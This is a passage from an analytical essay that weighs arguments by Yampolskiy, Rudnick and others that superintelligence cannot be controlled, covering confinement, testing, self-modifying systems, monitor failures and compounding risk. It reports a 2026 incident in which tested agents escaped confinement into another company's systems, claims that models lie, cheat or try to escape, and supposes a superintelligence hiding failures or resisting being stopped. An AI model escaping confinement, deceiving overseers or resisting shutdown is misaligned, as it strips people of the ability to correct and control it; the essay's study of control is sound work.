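2. Anyone who solves the control problem can limit what the superintelligence does.
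3. Anyone who can limit what a superintelligence does is at least as intelligent as it is.
4. So a human who solved the control problem would be at least as intelligent as the superintelligence, which contradicts the definition.
5. So no human can solve the control problem.

The argument depends almost entirely on the third step, which is false as a general rule about intelligence. Rudnick himself gives a counterexample. The fungus *Ophiocordyceps* has no brain, yet it severely limits the ants it infects. It makes an infected ant bite into a leaf high in a tree, where the fungus grows out of the ant's body and infects other ants. A study he cites found the fungus in the ants' muscles but not in their brains, so it seems to move the body directly without changing what the ant wants.

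People can confine someone whose work they don't understand. In 1940 the French authorities imprisoned the mathematician André Weil in Rouen for failing to report for military service. He did some of his best work in his cell, and his guards didn't need to understand it to keep him there.

Rudnick answers that his premise covers only superintelligences, so the example of an ant doesn't refute it. He then asks why limiting a superintelligence should require intelligence when limiting an ant does not, and admits that "a true answer to this question is unknown". He suggests that, just as creatures with enough brain power seem to become conscious, minds above some level of intelligence might become impossible for lesser minds to limit. This may be so, but he gives no evidence for it.

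He also compares control to chess. Nobody can beat AlphaZero, a game-playing program made by DeepMind, in a fair game. A person might win by cheating, for example by taking days over each move while AlphaZero had only minutes, or by getting help from a stronger computer. Rudnick thinks controlling a superintelligence would be a game whose only rules are the laws of physics, so the more intelligent side must win.

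But the laws of physics don't forbid anyone to take longer over a move or to use another computer. They also allow one side to choose the starting position. The strongest chess program would lose to a competent amateur if it began with a bare king against a king and queen. A superintelligence would begin on hardware that people had built, with whatever connections they had given it. That position might be strong or weak, and we can't tell which from the definition of superintelligence.

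So the restriction avoids the counterexample without giving a reason to believe the premise. Suppose somebody argues that nobody can lift a piano, because a lifter must weigh at least as much as what it lifts. Ants refute this rule by carrying many times their own weight. If the rule is restricted to pianos, ants no longer refute it, but the reason for believing it is gone, and a person can still disprove it by lifting a piano with a block and tackle.

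The restricted premise also gives the conclusion no independent support. By definition, no human is as intelligent as a superintelligence, so, for humans, the premise "only someone at least as intelligent can limit it" is equivalent to the conclusion "no human can limit it". Someone who doubts the conclusion therefore has no reason to accept the premise.

### Limits that last

Rudnick considers two ways people might still limit a superintelligence. They could give an AI a goal while it was only as intelligent as they are, and it might keep that goal as it improved. Yudkowsky and Bostrom illustrate this with Gandhi, who would have refused to press a button that made him want to kill people, because he didn't want people to die. Alternatively, the superintelligence might consent to limits. If engineers copied a human mind onto a very fast computer, they could ask it not to harm anyone, and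 it might agree.

He replies that these would be insignificant forms of control. By his definition, a limit is significant only if it would not exist without human intervention and it lasts as long as the superintelligence does. The first condition excludes limits such as the speed of light. The second is supposed to exclude goals and consent, because both can change. For example, Gandhi could have suffered a brain injury that altered his moral judgement, and a cosmic ray could flip a bit in the machine's memory.

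The reply treats a limit that might end as one that will. If a superintelligence happened to keep its goal for as long as it existed, the goal would meet both conditions. Rudnick objects that we could not know in advance that the goal would last. That is true, but it does not make a lasting goal logically impossible. A claim of logical impossibility is false if there is even one possible world in which the cosmic ray misses and the goal lasts.

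If the definition of significant control did require a guarantee, it would exclude far too much. Nobody would have significant control of a pocket calculator, because a cosmic ray can flip a bit in a calculator too. Even a being more intelligent than a superintelligence wouldn't have significant control of it, although Rudnick thinks such a being could control it. Significant control would then mean the same as full control, which people don't have over anything physical.

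It is still reasonable to worry that if control of a superintelligence depended on its goodwill, people would lose control when they lost that goodwill. Governments depend on their soldiers' willingness to obey in much the same way. That willingness has lasted for centuries in some countries, while in others the army takes over every few years.

### Roughly equal power

Yampolskiy said on The Great Simplification that nobody could create a safe human. He added that people have always had the same power and intelligence, "give or take", so a group can restrain any one person. He expects a superintelligence to be a million times smarter, which would make it too smart for a group of people to restrain.

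Neither his unpredictability proof nor the undecidability proof depends on a gap of this size. The unpredictability proof works even if one party is only slightly smarter, like the baker's tax adviser, and the undecidability proof involves no comparison of intelligence. The appeal to power is a separate argument. Its premises are that people can control one another because each is weaker than everyone else combined, and that a superintelligence would be stronger than everyone else combined.

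The first premise is old and mostly right. Thomas Hobbes wrote in 1651 that even the weakest man can kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by joining with others. But equal strength has never guaranteed control. Stalin was no stronger than other men, yet he ruled the Soviet Union for about 25 years until he died of a stroke. Caligula lasted less than four years before officers of his own guard killed him. Rough equality does ensure that a tyrant needs other people, some of whom may turn on him.

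The second premise doesn't follow from the definition of superintelligence. Weil was cleverer than his guards, but he was still in prison. A system could be better than anyone at designing drugs and have no bank account, no laboratory and no way to send a message. However, its owners would have strong reasons to give it all three, because it would then earn them more money, and it might acquire further power by persuasion or theft. How much power a system's intelligence would give it is an empirical question. The answer depends partly on what people connect the system to and whether they have other AI systems on their side.

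The choice between degree and kind is misleading, because a difference in degree can be relevant if it crosses a threshold. Suppose that a hundred villagers can together restrain anyone up to a hundred times as strong as one of them. They can control a giant with the strength of 99 villagers but not one with the strength of 101, even though the two giants differ only slightly. The proofs don't locate the threshold for AI, and nobody has measured it.

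### More situations than anyone can test

Yampolskiy said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that a general system has an "infinite test surface", so testers could never test every situation it might face or even know what to look for. He compared people trying to foresee a superintelligence's methods to squirrels planning to kill humans. The squirrels would never think of most of the methods that humans could use against them.

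The undecidability proof does rely on unlimited inputs, since it assumes that a superintelligence could receive any input a universal machine can. But the same is true of laptops, and even much simpler devices have more possible inputs than anyone can test. A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible pairs of inputs. Testing them all at a billion per second would take about 10^22 years. Engineers trust such circuits because they know how the circuits handle each digit, which gives them good reason to expect the untested sums to be correct.

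In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely discovered that Intel's Pentium processor gave slightly inaccurate answers to certain divisions. Intel had left a few entries out of a table inside the chip, and estimated that the fault would affect about one in nine billion random divisions. It offered free replacements, at a cost of $475 million, and chip makers began to rely more on formal verification.

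Tests alone give weaker evidence than people tend to assume. If a system passes *n* independent tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*, because a system with that rate would have only a 5% chance of passing them all. To show with the same confidence that a system fails less than once in a million decisions, testers would need about three million decisions without a failure. The tests would also have to resemble real use. The calculation would not apply if a superintelligence recognised the tests or later met situations that nobody had imagined.

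An examiner has the same difficulty with a trainee pharmacist, who will meet far more combinations of patients and drugs than any exam can cover. The examiner relies on experience of earlier pharmacists, who mostly reasoned about new prescriptions as they had about the ones in the exam. Engineers testing a circuit rely on its design. Nobody yet has either kind of assurance about a superintelligence, and that lack is a much better reason for concern than the number of situations it could face. But the lack is in people's present knowledge, and research on the inside of neural networks could change that.

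### Systems that rewrite themselves

Yampolskiy grants that engineers can verify small programs that don't change. When Fridman asked whether anyone could verify a system that keeps rewriting its own code, Yampolskiy answered "No" and said the system could always cheat by storing parts of its code elsewhere in its environment.

In his 2022 paper on controllability, Yampolskiy analyses only the worst case, a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself, because anyone who could control that could also control simpler systems. This is a sensible choice for someone looking for a solution, but it works less well for someone arguing that there is none. A proof that the worst case can't be controlled wouldn't show that simpler systems can't be, so at most it would give us a reason not to build a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself.

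Legislatures can also rewrite themselves by changing the rules by which they make laws. Germany's 1949 constitution lets parliament amend most of its articles by a two-thirds majority, but forbids any amendment that affects the principle of human dignity or the basic democratic order. Parliament has amended it more than sixty times without changing those principles. The protected clauses could still fail, because they depend on judges and citizens to uphold them, and a revolution could abolish them.

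Designers could likewise let an AI rewrite most of itself while keeping the limits on its access to files and networks in a separate system that it had no permission to change. The AI could not remove those limits by hiding code elsewhere, although it might by finding a bug in them. The main difference from a parliament is speed. A constitutional amendment takes months and the newspapers report on it, whereas an AI could make thousands of changes in an afternoon. People could insist on approving each change, but a rival who didn't would probably make faster progress. This is a strong practical argument for caution, based much more on economics and engineering than on computability.

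### Unsolved or unsolvable

Yampolskiy criticizes researchers for working on AI control without proof that the problem is solvable. Computer scientists, he says, normally check first that a problem doesn't belong to a class of unsolvable ones. He is right that nobody has proved that people can control a superintelligence, but people routinely start companies without proof that they can control those either.

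Yampolskiy also quotes Yudkowsky's warning that "impossible" can mean either that somebody has proved a contradiction from stated axioms or only that the speaker can't see how to do something. Yudkowsky adds that calling friendly AI impossible is a claim about every possible design for a mind, which a single counterexample would refute. Yampolskiy says he means the first kind. His comparison with perpetual motion suggests how high a standard that is. Physicists reject perpetual motion machines because of the conservation of energy, a law that countless experiments have confirmed. There is no similarly well-confirmed law that a more intelligent thing always escapes a less intelligent one, and the example of the ant is evidence against it.

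A debate on the Effective Altruism Forum asked whether the control problem is unsolved or unsolvable. The argument that it is unsolvable draws on the work of Forrest Landry and concerns machinery that learns and makes its own replacement parts. To control its effects on the world, the machinery would have to detect them, model them, predict where they lead, compare that with its goals and correct any errors. It could do this for only a tiny part of what its components do. Meanwhile, components whose side effects helped produce more components like them would become more common. Machines work well in conditions that kill people; silicon, for instance, melts only above 1,400 °C. So the machinery would gradually make the planet unliveable, even if nobody had given it a harmful goal. Landry estimates that this would take less than 500 years.

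One critic replied that a superintelligence would notice the danger and choose another course if it cared about people. The answer was that a superintelligence could not track its own side effects well enough to do this, and that the critic had to prove that it could.

The human body is a useful parallel. The brain can't monitor what each of the body's roughly 30 trillion cells is doing. Cells that multiply faster than their neighbours become more common, which is how cancers begin. Yet the body keeps most of these cells in check for decades without central supervision, by repairing DNA, making damaged cells destroy themselves and sending immune cells to kill others. So incomplete monitoring doesn't necessarily lead to rapid loss of control. But about two in five Americans develop cancer at some point, which suggests that Landry is right to take this kind of selection seriously.

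The argument includes the concession that every method of control is incomplete. Its question is whether more control is possible than is necessary, and answering that requires estimating both amounts for a particular kind of machine. Yudkowsky made a similar point in 2006, when he wrote that an impossibility proof would have to show, for example, that an AI could not modify itself many times while keeping the total chance of failure low.

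### A million chances to fail

Small chances of error add up over many decisions. If a system has an independent one-in-a-million chance of a disastrous error each time it makes a decision, the chance that it makes a million decisions without one is (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 37%. The chance of at least one such error is about 63%.

Yampolskiy's own example is far more demanding. He told Fridman that more resources could raise our confidence in a system to 99.9% and beyond but never to 100%, and that a system making a billion decisions a second for a hundred years would still run into trouble. That is about 3 × 10^18 decisions. Keeping the total chance of disaster to 1% would require a chance per decision of at most about 3 in 10^21. Showing this by testing alone would take about 10^21 tests without a failure, or some 32,000 years at a billion tests a second.

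The same reasoning applies to any large operation. Airlines make tens of millions of flights a year, so even a tiny chance of a crash on each flight makes a crash somewhere likely. People keep flying because each crash harms a limited number of people and investigators learn from it. Yampolskiy thinks superintelligence is different in this respect. The victim of an ordinary hack can get a new password and a new credit card, he says, but humanity can't be replaced.

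The proofs don't mention irreversible harm, but it is the most important of the proposed differences, because it turns "there will be a failure some day" from a truism into a threat. The combined argument is no longer a theorem, however. It needs a failure rate, an assumption about how failures are related and a reason to think that nobody could recover from one. A risk of 1% a year for a century also comes to about 63%, and this is how the total changes with the assumptions:

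| What happens to the 1% yearly risk | Chance of at least one disaster in 100 years |
|---|---|
| It stays the same, and each year is independent of the others | 63% |
| It stays the same, but people reverse nine failures out of ten in time | 10% |
| It falls to a half of 1% in year 2, a third in year 3 and so on | 5% |
| It halves every year | 2% |
| It comes from one hidden flaw, which the system either has or lacks from the start | 1% |

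In the last row, the system has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that would cause a disaster in the first year. If it gets through that year without one, it doesn't have the flaw, and the remaining years add no risk. Real systems probably fall between this case and one in which each year's risk is completely independent of the others.

Correlated errors can also weaken monitoring. If two monitors are copies of the same model and make the same mistakes, the second catches nothing the first misses.

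If the yearly risk keeps falling, a system can have some risk every year and still be likely to survive forever. If the risk halves every year, the total never rises much above 2%. If it falls more slowly, as in the third row, disaster is certain eventually, but the chance after a million years is still only about 13%. So Yampolskiy's point that safety never reaches 100% doesn't establish that failure is inevitable.

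The rate might not fall, though. Yampolskiy expects each further gain in reliability to take far more resources than the last, and more capable systems might find new ways to fail. But most of a billion decisions a second would be harmless, like choosing the next word of a recipe, and people can also reduce the number that could lead to disaster.

Whether anyone could reverse a failure depends on the failure. If a superintelligence gave a patient the wrong dose, doctors could still treat him. If it took control of the power stations and the army, there might be nobody left who could correct it. Someone who thinks that every failure would be of the second kind needs a reason beyond greater intelligence alone.

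Nuclear weapons offer a parallel case for irreversible harm. Since the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, several states have controlled their arsenals without any guarantee that they would keep control. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm. The lack of a nuclear war so far is only limited reassurance, because even if the risk had been 1% in every year since 1949, the chance of avoiding one would still have been about 46%.

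The proves-too-much objection is weak when the parallel case is nuclear weapons. The objection works only if the parallel conclusion is plainly false, but it seems true that nobody can guarantee control of nuclear weapons and that this is alarming.

### What designers can choose

Some of the differences make a superintelligence easier to control than a person. In *Why I expect successful (narrow) alignment*, Baumann argues that designers have "complete freedom" over an artificial agent's structure, goals and contact with the outside world. He adds that they need only one approach that works and that, unlike people who fight crime, they have no opponent trying to thwart them. He also expects companies to spend heavily on control, because an AI is not much use unless it reliably does what its owner wants.

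He uses "success" to mean that AI systems behave broadly as their operators intend, with occasional faults that are usually not catastrophic. This is close to everyday control. He puts the chance of success at about 90%, or about 80% after accounting for other thoughtful people who are less hopeful.

In its reply to Alfonseca and colleagues, CSER argues that people are hard to predict partly because nobody designed them to be predictable, whereas programmers can write programs to be transparent.

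"Complete freedom" exaggerates developers' control. They choose a neural network's structure and training, but they don't choose the billions of numbers that training produces, and they may not discover what goals those numbers encode. Baumann concedes in a footnote that there may be a trade-off between performance and controllability. Developers are also free to choose a dangerous system that earns more than a safe one.

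Critics of Baumann's essay also objected that commercial pressure rewards an AI that makes money this year, which may not be one that is safe in the long run. Baumann hopes that AI systems could learn from people that manipulation is unwelcome. The critics replied that people learned to tell help from manipulation by dealing with other people, and might not recognise manipulation by an AI.

Baumann also doubts that a single system will overtake people at everything at once. He thinks many separate systems may surpass people in one field at a time, so that people can deal with problems as they arise. One of his critics answered that an economy full of AIs would be harder to control than a single AI, and Yampolskiy agrees that several are harder to make safe than one. Baumann replied that when one system among many fails, it probably can't take over the world, so there is time to react. He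 didn't claim that such a world would be safer overall.

Neither people's advantages nor a superintelligence's settle whether people could control it, but an argument that counts only the machine's advantages will make control look harder than it is.

### The events of 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their confinement and entered another company's systems. Yampolskiy discussed the incident with The Great Simplification on 1 September. He was encouraged that, as far as he knew, at least two leading developers had paused their most advanced research for a couple of weeks. He also mentioned a letter in which perhaps 1,200 employees of such companies asked the government to make it possible for them to slow down.

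He was less impressed by what developers do with their test results. He claimed that every report on an existing model describes it lying, cheating or trying to escape, and that the developers release it anyway. If that is true, the tests worked and the developers ignored the results, which is a failure of management rather than a limit on what anyone can test.

Yampolskiy also said that the July incident confirmed the claim he published in 2012, that AI would escape from any confinement. The incident is evidence that the confinement in use was inadequate. But the agents were not superintelligent, so a property that only superintelligences have can't explain their escape. Investigators should look for flaws in that particular confinement before they appeal to a theorem.

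The incident does support a more modest argument, that if present systems can get past a barrier, more capable ones presumably will too. How worrying this is depends on whether developers can improve the barriers faster than the systems improve. Yampolskiy also asked what else AI systems might have done that nobody has noticed. Nobody can tell from the known incidents, because those are the ones that somebody detected.

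The pauses suggest that developers can stop work when they want to and that people can still intervene after a failure. This is evidence of everyday control, but it is weaker evidence that people could control a superintelligence, which might hide a failure or resist being stopped. Yampolskiy welcomed the pauses but thinks only a permanent ban on building a general superintelligence would be enough.

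He also noted that developers used to test a system and then decide whether it was safe to release, but a sufficiently capable system could do its damage during the test. This fits the July incident, in which the agents got out while under test, so a developer who wants to test a more capable system will need a way to contain it before she knows what it can do.
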